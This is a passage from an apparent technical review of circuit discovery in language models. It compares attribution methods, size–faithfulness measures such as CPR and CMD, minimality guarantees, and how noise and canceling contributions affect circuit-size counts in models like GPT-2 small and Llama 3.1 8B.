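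The conversion also puts circuits of whole components at a disadvantage. The smallest circuits in the benchmark may contain 0.1 percent of the edges, about 12 in this graph, which is too few for even one complete head from the tenth layer. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with the same basic attribution method, the average distance from full faithfulness was 0.38 for circuits of whole components and 0.03 for circuits of edges. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor scores of whole components to the number of edges each one counts as, so the gap doesn't show that IOI involves many heads. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) kept the same conversion for a competition between search methods, where a common rule matters more than the meaning of the unit.

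The rule would be harder to defend for learned features. If each feature counted as its share of the dictionary, a researcher could make every feature count half as much by training a dictionary twice as large.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

Comparing raw counts across units is reasonable when each unit is a single number and everything else about the test is the same. The comparison of MLP activations with MLP outputs meets this standard, since it used the same model, prompts, score and type of ablation for both. It supports the claim that one list is about 100 times shorter than the other, but not that the explanation is 100 times simpler, because a reader would still have to learn what each neuron does.

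Features and neurons can be compared in the same way if a study ablates the error vectors. A study that keeps the error vectors should report their number and dimensions separately, along with the circuit's faithfulness without them. The feature and neuron circuits must also leave the same other components intact.

A ratio between the number of heads and the number of neurons means very little, because a head is a much larger object. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit, for example, are not a smaller explanation than 200 neurons. Researchers can convert a list of neurons into a list of the MLP layers that contain them, but they have to measure faithfulness again for those layers, because restoring the other neurons can change the output. Converting a list of layers into a list of neurons requires a new search.

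Percentages are also hard to compare across units, because their denominators differ. At six token positions, Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.75 million pairs of a neuron and a position, so 200 pairs are 0.007 percent of the total, while the IOI circuit includes 18 percent of its model's heads. Most of that difference comes from the choice of unit. The weighted edge count works for ranking search methods on one model and task, as *MIB* does, but not for judging which of two behaviors has the simpler explanation when their circuits use different units.

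## Ranking components and drawing the curve of size against faithfulness

Once researchers have chosen the behavior, the score and the unit, they have to find the components. GPT-2 small has more than 10^28 sets of 26 heads, too many to test. Instead, researchers give each component an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the behavior, and sort the components by that score. They then build larger and larger circuits by adding components from the top of the list, and plot each circuit's faithfulness against its size to get the size–faithfulness curve.

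### Patching one component at a time

The most direct way to score a component is activation patching, which replaces only that component's activation with its value on the counterfactual prompt and measures how far the logit difference falls. Patching can also run in reverse, starting from the counterfactual prompt, restoring one component to its value on the original prompt, and measuring how much of the logit difference returns.

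Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, tested both versions on the twelve combinations of model and task in the *MIB* benchmark. The reverse version, which restores single components, ranked them hardly better on average than a random order. This is probably because a behavior often needs several components together, so restoring one achieves little.

Activation patching needs one run of the model per component and prompt. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task. Scoring edges takes far more runs, because the same model has up to 1,592,881 of them. Scoring them all on 100 prompts would take about 159 million runs.

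### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. A backward pass through the model computes the gradient for every component at once, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the component's output changes. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant:

estimated effect = (value on the prompt − value on the counterfactual) × gradient

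Edge attribution patching scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. It takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example in which 4X is multiplied by 5X, with X = 3. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, and it falls to 0 if X is set to 0, so the true effect of X is 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the estimate is 3 × 120 = 360. Transformers contain many such products, for example between queries and keys.

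Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original prompt. In the example, the gradient at any X is 40X, so its average between 0 and 3 is 60, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 180. With five evenly spaced points, the last at X = 3, the estimate is 216, and with thirty it is 186. Each point requires another backward pass.

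Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, but changes the rules of that pass. RelP, the version used to find the 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement, gives each factor of some products half the credit, which would correct the example above. It also treats attention weights as constants, so a head gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is the main function of the S-inhibition heads in IOI. On IOI in GPT-2 small, RelP ranked heads and MLP layers no better than chance. When Arora and colleagues let credit pass through the attention weights, RelP's score on the benchmark's main measure rose from 0.25 to 1.41.

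Even an ordinary gradient can miss important attention. If a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, reducing its attention to one only shifts the weight to the other. The output stays the same and the gradient is zero, although the two tokens together may be essential. Edin and colleagues reduce this problem by spreading the attention over more tokens during the backward pass.

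### Learned masks and Matryoshka Attribution

Mask learning uses training to choose components. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how its own output is mixed with its counterfactual output. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the right answer, while a penalty pushes them toward 0. The penalty's strength determines the circuit's size, so researchers need a new training run for each size. They also have to tune the penalty, and training can be unstable.

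Matryoshka Attribution learns a single order for all sizes. It is named after Russian nesting dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the algorithm trains only one score per component:

1. Set every score to 0.
2. Draw a pair of prompts and a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
3. Find the constant c for which the mask values, sigmoid(score + c), add up to k. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
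4. Run the model with each component's output set to mask value × own output + (1 − mask value) × counterfactual output.
5. Change the scores slightly in the direction that improves the answer, then return to step 2.

At the end, the k components with the highest scores form the circuit of size k.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. All three values rise with the budget, so no component drops out as the circuit grows. The algorithm needs no size penalty because step 3 makes the mask values add up to the budget.

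Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the first update averaged over budgets ranks components nearly the same way as a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later updates differ because they measure each component's effect with the other components retained in amounts set by the current scores.

### Drawing and reading the curve

Mueller and colleagues test each ranking by keeping 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the components, and they plot each circuit's faithfulness against its size. The simplest summary of the curve is the smallest size that reaches a chosen faithfulness, such as 85 percent. But which of two rankings looks better can depend on that threshold, so *MIB* uses two areas computed over all the sizes.

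The integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. The trapezoid rule estimates both areas by multiplying the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends, then adding the results.

Consider two rankings tested at five sizes:

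| Share of components kept | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of ranking A | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness of ranking B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 |

The intervals have widths of 0.009, 0.09, 0.4 and 0.5, so the two areas under the curve are:

CPR of A = 0.009 × 0.725 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.975 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.98

CPR of B = 0.009 × 0.25 + 0.09 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 1.08

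B has the higher CPR, although A recovers more than twice as much of the behavior with 1 percent of the components. One reason is that B gains area wherever its faithfulness exceeds 1. The other is that circuits with more than a tenth of the components take up 90 percent of the horizontal axis. Even a random order typically has a CPR of about 0.25, because its curve has to rise from 0 to 1 and usually does so between half of the model and all of it.

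CMD counts B's excess as an error. For A, the distances from 1 are 0.4, 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0, which give a CMD of 0.02. For B they are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which give 0.15. However, CMD also gives small circuits little weight.

A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold increase in size the same width. The four intervals then have widths of 1, 1, 0.70 and 0.30. Dividing the area by the total width of 3 gives 0.87 for A and 0.75 for B.

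This result depends on the smallest size tested. Without the circuits at 0.001, B would have the larger area on the logarithmic scale (1.00 against 0.94), because its excess at 0.1 would count for more. The circuit recognition score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoids this by treating any faithfulness above 1 as 1. It then averages the values, weighting each by the spacing between neighboring sizes on the logarithmic scale.

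| Measure | Ranking A | Ranking B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested share with faithfulness of at least 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.1 | A |
| CPR | 0.98 | 1.08 | B |
| CMD | 0.02 | 0.15 | A |
| Area on a logarithmic scale | 0.87 | 0.75 | A |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.84 | 0.59 | A |

Arora and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale for their measure, compactness, but they replace faithfulness with accuracy, the fraction of cases in which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual's answer. The value at each size therefore can't exceed 1. Exceeding the full model's logit difference doesn't lower a circuit's compactness or its circuit recognition score, so a reader still needs CMD to see whether the circuit behaves like the model.

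The measures also order real curves differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The early ranking recovered some of the behavior with even the smallest circuits, while the late ranking recovered nothing until it had about 1 percent of the components, then exceeded the full model's score. The late ranking had the higher CPR, 1.01 against 0.94, and a slightly better CMD, but the early ranking had the higher circuit recognition score, 0.76 against 0.59. The early ranking is clearly more useful for measuring how few components explain a behavior.

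### Benchmark results

The table gives averages for rankings of whole heads and MLP layers, which Arora and colleagues measured on the benchmark's validation prompts.

| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP, relevance propagation that includes attention weights | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
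| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Learned mask, one training run | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka Attribution has by far the highest CPR, but its compactness is almost equal to that of integrated gradients with ten points. Most of its CPR advantage therefore comes from larger circuits and from exceeding the full model's score. It also needs fewer backward passes. Without training, its CPR was only 1.33, about the same as for integrated gradients.

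The contrast is even greater with edges. Matryoshka Attribution leads the benchmark's official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. But its compactness on the validation prompts was 0.83, while integrated gradients with five points reached 0.93. Sampling small budgets more often during training raised Matryoshka Attribution's compactness above 0.9 and slightly lowered its CPR.

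A CPR of 5.6 means that faithfulness, averaged over all sizes, is more than five times that of the full model. Training rewarded a large logit difference, which favored leaving out components that oppose the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the published Matryoshka rankings of heads and MLP layers, and their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92. Their own method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads instead of single heads and averaged about 0.24. For comparison, Arad and colleagues report CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 for random orders of edges.

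The Matryoshka rankings are still useful. They had a higher circuit recognition score for faithfulness than JuntaLearner in the same comparison, so their circuits recovered the behavior at smaller sizes. The algorithm also accepts other losses, so a researcher who wants to explain the model's actual behavior could choose a loss that measures the difference from the full model's output.

The methods disagree mainly about MLP layers. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did, but ranked MLP layers very differently. On tests with heads only, the average circuit recognition score was 0.59 for exact patching and 0.58 for Matryoshka Attribution. The choice of method therefore affects the list of important MLP layers more than the list of important heads.

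The same scores can give different circuits depending on how researchers rank negative scores. Sorting by signed score puts components that oppose the answer last, while sorting by absolute value puts the strongest of them near the top, which makes sense if the aim is to match the whole model. With exact patching, the circuit recognition score was 0.59 when components were sorted by signed score and 0.50 when they were sorted by absolute value.

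One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe recalculated edge scores on resampled prompts and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. It then chose a fixed proportion of edges with positive scores and filled the remaining places by absolute value. It also used integer programming, an optimization technique, to assemble the circuit. Its method achieved some of the lowest CMD values in the competition, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary integrated gradients.

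### Why every measured size is an upper bound

If a circuit with 200 components reaches the target, the smallest circuit that does so in the same test has at most 200 components. It could have far fewer, because the search may have missed it.

A search can miss small circuits if it is trained too briefly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Arora and colleagues trained the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution for ten times as many steps, and its compactness rose from 0.74 to 0.96 because small circuits gave the right answer much more often. A circuit size read from the first curve would have overestimated how many edges the task needs.

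A single ranking may miss the smallest circuit even if every component is scored perfectly. Each larger circuit taken from a ranking contains all the smaller ones, but the best circuit with ten components need not contain the best circuit with five. To see how much this matters, Arora and colleagues trained separate masks for different sizes. On average, the larger circuit contained 97 percent of the smaller one's components with one kind of mask and 90 percent with another. The restriction seems mild on most tasks, though with the second kind of mask the average fell to 80 percent on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B.

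### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this search for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers like a transformer's MLP layers. The basic problem is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on that input. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

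Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow, and so is approximating it. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, as well as ones that can get within any chosen percentage of its size. They also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that the smallest IOI circuit is hard to find. Trained networks may have more orderly structure than the ones in the proofs. But the results do mean that no fast method can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every case, and a method that does well on some tasks may do poorly on others.

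Weaker goals are easier to reach. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a tiny network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

- v1 outputs x2.
- v2 and v3 both output x1.
- v4 and v5 both output 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 otherwise.
- v6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. The two duplicate pairs cancel, so the result always equals x2.

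| Grade | Meaning | Example | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable to the circuit | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | about log n |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 | up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v2, v4 | n, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
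| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | v1 | no efficient general method known |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 shows why testing components one at a time is not enough. Removing only v2 or only v3 breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v1, which gives the right output by itself.

A binary search quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit from a list of components in any order, such as a ranking. The empty circuit fails the test and the full model passes, so at some point in the list adding one more component turns a failing circuit into a passing one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 19 tests for the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the last component added makes that circuit fail, but many of the components before it in the list may be unnecessary. The smallest passing size on a size–faithfulness curve has only this same guarantee,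 even if one tests every size.

### Methods with guarantees

To get a subset-minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and try removing each component in turn, leaving it out if the remaining circuit still passes. One pass is enough if adding components can never make a passing circuit fail. The usual tests on language models lack this property, because adding a component that opposes the answer, such as a negative name mover, can lower the score.

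Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which has this property under certain conditions. The circuit must match the network within a set tolerance for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly changed versions of an image. It must also do so for every replacement value that inputs in such a region can produce. A program called a verifier checks the whole region mathematically instead of sampling from it.

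The same property can also be used to prove a lower bound on circuit size. If removing a group of components from the full network makes it fail, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Suppose the verifier finds three such groups: {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The smallest set that includes a member of each group is {a, c}, so every working circuit has at least two components. If {a, c} itself passes the test, it is a smallest working circuit.

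Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers, looking for groups of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit from the one-pass search was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit passes the same test.

A separate experiment tested circuits against slight changes to the input only. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, an ordinary search that tested sampled images took less than a second and found circuits with 16.5 filters on average, but only 46.5 percent of these circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. The search with a verifier took about 50 minutes per circuit and found circuits with 19.2 filters on average, and all of these circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so these guarantees do not extend to circuits in large language models.

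## Components with small effects and the cost of the last few percent

The faithfulness target determines where even a perfect search stops adding components. The choice of target matters because a few components have large attribution scores and a great many have small ones. In a typical example from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 small and estimated how much each feature contributed to the logit difference on IOI. At the names and the final token, 1,612 features were active. The top 48 accounted for half of the total absolute score, the top 193 for 80 percent and the top 343 for 90 percent. The other 1,269 accounted for the remaining 10 percent.

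### A power-law example

A simple model shows how strongly the count can depend on the target. Suppose that the largest effect is 1, that the component ranked k has an effect of k^(−a), and that all the effects are positive and add up. The exponent a determines how quickly the effects shrink. If the list of components is endless and a is greater than 1, the total is finite, and the share still missing after the first n components is approximately:

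missing share ≈ n^(1 − a) / ((a − 1) × total)

If the k-th largest effect is 1/k^a, then with a = 2 the effects add up to 1.645. The first five (1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25) make up 89.0 percent of that total, and the sixth raises the share to 90.7 percent. With a = 1.2 the total is 5.59, and the effects after the first n add up to about 5 / n^0.2. This remainder falls to 10 percent of the total, or 0.559, when n = 8.94^5, which is about 57,000.

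| Exponent a | Components for 90 percent | For 95 percent | For 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 61 |
| 1.5 | 59 | 234 | about 5,900 |
| 1.2 | about 57,000 | about 1.8 million | about 5.7 billion |

Halving the missing share multiplies the count by 2^(1/(a − 1)), which is 2 when a = 2 and 32 when a = 1.2. Two behaviors with similar counts at a low target could therefore have very different counts at a high one.

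The largest numbers in the table depend on the assumption of an endless list. A model the size of GPT-2 small has 46,080 components if one counts every MLP neuron and every dimension of every attention head's output. If the list ends there, a = 1.2 gives about 2,100 components for 90 percent and 30,500 for 99 percent. The 90 percent count is 27 times smaller than with an endless list, but going from 90 to 99 percent still takes about 28,400 more components. With a = 2, cutting off the list makes no visible difference.

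Real scores may not follow a power law. For the 1,612 features above, a power law with an exponent of about 0.94 correctly puts half of the total in the top 48 features, but it puts 90 percent in the top 850 or so, when the actual number is 343. The smallest scores fall off faster than a power law predicts.

The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful, because a behavior often needs several components together. The assumption that all effects are positive is false, because some components, such as the negative name movers in IOI, oppose the behavior. A growing circuit can therefore reach the target, fall below it when opposing components are added, and reach it again later.

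### What 95 percent costs in two versions of GPT-2

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to increase its errors. Elimadi used it to produce two models that were equally good at IOI but had different internal structures. Both started from the released GPT-2 small and trained on the same billion tokens. For the robust model, half of the training loss came from inputs whose token vectors the attack had moved by up to a tenth of their average length. Both models chose the right name on more than 99 percent of IOI prompts.

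Elimadi then ranked each model's 32,491 edges by the absolute value of their integrated-gradient scores and measured faithfulness on 200 prompts with the names swapped in the counterfactuals.

| Edges kept | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, standard model | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Faithfulness, robust model | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

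The standard model needs fewer edges than the robust model at a target of 70 percent (512 versus 1,000), but more at 90 percent (4,000 versus 1,000) and at 95 percent (16,000, nearly half of the graph, versus 2,000). A researcher who reported only one of these targets could conclude that adversarial training makes circuits larger, or that it makes them eight times smaller.

The counts are rough because Elimadi tested only sixteen sizes. A count of 16,000 means the standard model crossed the target somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges. Its curve is also almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small change in the target could move the count by thousands.

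The robust model's 95 percent count has a different weakness. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.97 with 2,000 edges but only 0.92 with 4,000. If a circuit counted only when every larger circuit tested also stayed above the target, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of two. The 90 percent result does not have this problem.

The robust model's advantage at high targets also appeared in further tests. Elimadi trained three other robust models that passed the same checks, and they needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90 percent and 2,000 for 95 percent. With a different training corpus, the standard model needed 8,000 edges for 95 percent and the robust model needed 2,000.

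The reversal at 70 percent is less reliable. One of the other robust models tied with the standard model, and on the second corpus the robust model needed fewer edges even at 70 percent. Elimadi does not treat anything below 85 percent as a circuit, so by his standard the reversal occurs only in incomplete circuits.

The flat stretch in the standard model's curve does not look like a power law, under which each doubling of the circuit would remove the same fraction of the missing share. The curve may flatten because the edges are ranked by absolute value, which adds opposing edges that can offset the supporting ones. Elimadi suggests the same explanation for why circuits of up to 64 edges score below 0 in both models. He did not test a ranking by signed score, so the 16,000 edges may partly reflect the order in which he added them.

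### Contributions that cancel

Signs matter even more in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which counts the components behind single predictions without ablating anything. Oskin trained his main model with GPT-2 small's architecture, and its 46,080 components are the neurons and attention dimensions described above. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of the predicted token on a given prompt is also an exact sum, with one term for each component and one that comes directly from the token's starting vector.

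Oskin asks how many components it takes to reach 90 percent of the total. "The total" can mean the net sum of the positive and negative terms, the sum of the positive terms only, or the sum of all the absolute values.

Consider a prediction in which 10 components add 1 each, 1,000 add 0.1 each and another 1,000 subtract 0.1 each:

| Total used | Its value | Components needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
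| Net sum | 10 | 9 |
| Positive terms only | 110 | 900 |
| Absolute values | 210 | 1,800 |

On 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, Oskin found medians of 53, 11,974 and 23,971 components, with the same model, predictions and contributions in all three cases. The largest median is about 452 times the smallest because the negative terms add up to about 20 times the net sum in magnitude, so the positive terms must add up to about 21 times the net sum.

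Unlike the edge counts above, the count of 53 barely depends on the target. In the models that Oskin checked, raising the target from 90 to 99 percent of the net sum increased the count by only about a fifth. He takes this as a sign that the remaining components add up to almost nothing.

However, the counting method also explains much of this stability. Components are added in order from most positive to most negative, so the running total passes the net sum while it is still climbing steeply. Adding more components would raise the total to about 21 times the net sum before the negative terms brought it back down. The top 53 account for only about 4 percent of all the positive contributions, and they would produce the net sum if all the other contributions canceled exactly.

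Oskin argues that the remaining components mostly move information between layers and keep the residual stream organized so that many features can share it. There is no reason to expect this work to favor the predicted token, so its contributions to that token's logit should be numerous, small and mixed in sign.

To test this, he first looked for other jobs that the remaining components could be doing, such as preparing information for later tokens. He zeroed everything at one position except the components in the signed count, and the model's loss on the next sixteen tokens rose by only 0.09, compared with an average loss of about 3. Keeping an equally large random set instead damaged later tokens about as much, but that comparison is uninformative because both versions remove more than 99 percent of the components at the position. The small increase in loss is better evidence that the remaining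 components do little for later tokens.

The remaining components could also be suppressing rival answers. Oskin examined positions where a plausible token lost to another and found that the contributions against the losing token were no larger than those against any other token. The model promoted the losing token too, but less strongly than the winner.

Oskin's positive evidence for housekeeping comes from predicting what each layer adds to the residual stream. In the median layer, a fixed linear formula applied to the layer's input accounts for 74 percent of the addition measured by length, or about 55 percent measured by squared length, the usual basis for reporting explained variance. When he replaced a single layer's output at one position with the formula's prediction, the model kept the same top token in a median of 92 percent of cases. Most of what a layer writes is therefore predictable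 without knowing which individual neurons are active, though it may still be necessary for the answer.

Some of the canceling contributions may come from neurons that are effectively off. Oskin trained two models that are nearly identical except for the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. ReLU outputs exactly 0 for all negative inputs, while softplus never quite reaches 0. The signed count was 32 for the ReLU model and 36 for the softplus model, but the absolute-value count was 3,133 for ReLU and 16,403 for softplus. The comparison isn't perfect, because the ReLU model is about 10 percent worse by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Even so, an absolute-value count that changes fivefold with the treatment of inactive neurons is a poor measure of how many components a prediction depends on.

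The signed count can also miss important components, because it credits only what a component writes directly to the output. The S-inhibition heads in IOI act by redirecting later heads, so this method could miss them. Oskin tested how much the count leaves out by ablating every component outside it. At the median, this reduced the predicted token's lead over its strongest rival by 10.84 logits, compared with 36.18 when an equally large random set was kept, so the chosen components clearly matter. But a lead of 10.84 logits corresponds to odds of about 50,000 to 1, and few predictions start with a lead that large. The 53 components account for 90 percent of the net contribution, but they don't reproduce 90 percent of the model's behavior when the others are ablated. Oskin uses a separate search to find sets that do reproduce the answer.

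### Small effects on particular prompts

Many small contributions may cancel on most prompts and still decide the answer on some. Suppose 20,000 components each add or subtract 0.01 from the logit difference between two tokens, with random signs. Their sum is 0 on average, but on a single prompt it is typically about 1.4 in either direction, since random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms (0.01 × √20,000 ≈ 1.4). That changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of about four, which matters little if one token is already much more likely but can decide the answer if the two are nearly tied.

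Oskin's medians cannot rule this out. He computes the cancellation separately for each prediction, so it isn't just an average over prompts. But he includes only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, and he reports that less confident predictions involve more components.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures how much of the total absolute score on a single prompt comes from low-ranked edges. It averages the ranks of all edges, weighting each rank by that edge's share of the total. If one edge has 90 percent of the total and a second has 10 percent, the average rank is 1.1, and if 100 edges have equal shares, it is 50.5. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, this average tended to be higher on prompts where the model's own preference was weaker. Small effects make up a larger share of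 the total when the model is nearly undecided because the highest-ranked edges contribute much less, while the low-ranked ones change little.

Faithfulness can take extreme values on such prompts. Wu and colleagues describe one subject–verb agreement prompt on which the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit differed from 1 by 0.267, while that of larger circuits differed from 1 by up to about 80.

They consider this mostly harmless, because faithfulness divides by the full model's effect, which is close to 0 on these prompts. If that effect is 0.001, a circuit whose effect differs from the model's by 0.08 gets a faithfulness score 80 away from the full score of 1. The undivided difference tends to be smaller on prompts with a weak preference, which supports their reading. The objection is still partly valid, because a small difference is enough to change the answer when the model has almost no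 preference between answers. A researcher who cares about such cases should check whether the circuit chooses the same token as the model on each prompt, as well as reporting average faithfulness.

### Real small effects and estimation noise

Oskin's contributions are exact, but most attribution scores are estimates averaged over a sample of prompts, and errors in those estimates can look like a long tail of small effects. Suppose 30,000 edges have no average effect, but their scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.01. After averaging over 100 prompts, the scores will typically be about 0.0008 away from 0. Their absolute values will add up to about 24, several times the full logit difference on IOI. If the errors are independent, the signed scores will typically add up to only about 0.2 in either direction.

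Using more prompts helps separate the two cases. With 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the absolute total from noise would fall from 24 to 2.4, while a total from real average effects would stay about the same.

This variation is large. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched edges in GPT-2 small one at a time, which gives exact effects for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half an edge's average effect. With the gradient estimates from attribution patching, it was often larger than the average. So some of the variation is real, and the gradient approximation adds more.

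The noise also affects which edges end up in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their prompts with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two such circuits shared 56 percent of the edges that appeared in either one. The researchers recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 80 percent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

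Some of the instability in circuits across prompt samples comes from the estimator rather than the model, and a better estimator can reduce it. Integrated gradients give equal weight to every step between the counterfactual and the original prompt. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the edge's activation changes during it. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as with equal weights, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

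Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed edge scores on ten samples of prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 6.5 percent did. As mentioned earlier, the team removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. This raised CPR on all six combinations of model and task they tested, but CMD, the distance from full faithfulness, got worse on four of the six. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it rose from 0.04 to 0.10. Removing edges that were only noise should not have made the circuits less like the model, so some of the discarded edges probably have real effects that are small or differ between prompts.

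*CIRCUS* (2026) requires less compute because it calculates the scores only once. It applies many different cutoffs to those scores, records how often each edge remains in the circuit, and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. This shows which edges depend on the researcher's choice of cutoff. It can't reveal errors in the scores, because every version of the circuit is built from the same ones. An edge with a small but real effect may also be classified as noise.

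The most direct way to test whether low-ranked components have a real effect is to restore or ablate them as a group and run the model on new prompts. In Elimadi's standard model, going from 8,000 to 16,000 edges raised faithfulness from 0.91 to 0.98. This gain was measured by running the model, so errors in the attribution scores can't have produced it, and at least some of the added 8,000 edges have a real effect. The test doesn't show which ones, and a better ranking might have placed them much higher.

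## Sets that are enough and sets that cannot be removed

Keeping a group of components and removing it are different experiments, and a group that matters a great deal in one may hardly matter in the other. To measure faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. If enough of the score remains, the circuit is a sufficient set. They can also ablate the circuit and let everything else run. The share of the score that disappears is the removal effect:

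removal effect = (score of full model − score with the circuit ablated) / (score of full model − score of empty circuit)

If ablating the circuit destroys the behavior, the circuit is a necessary set.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the empty circuit's is 0. A circuit that produces a logit difference of 2.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.80. If the model still scores 2.1 without that circuit, the removal effect is only (3.5 − 2.1) / 3.5 = 0.40. Both results can hold because the rest of the model can produce much of the logit difference without the circuit.

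### An OR and an AND

Suppose two tiny models each have two components, A and B, and both components are active on the prompt. The OR model gives the right answer if at least one component is active. The AND model gives the right answer only if both are active.

| Experiment | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A only | right answer | wrong answer |
| Ablate B only | right answer | wrong answer |
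| Ablate both | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| Start with both ablated, restore A only | right answer | wrong answer |
| Start with both ablated, restore B only | right answer | wrong answer |
| Smallest sufficient sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Smallest necessary sets | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |

Ablating one component at a time doesn't change the answer in the OR model, because the other component is enough to produce it. Restoring one component at a time doesn't recover the answer in the AND model, which needs both components. A language model can contain both arrangements, so scores from either method can miss components that matter.

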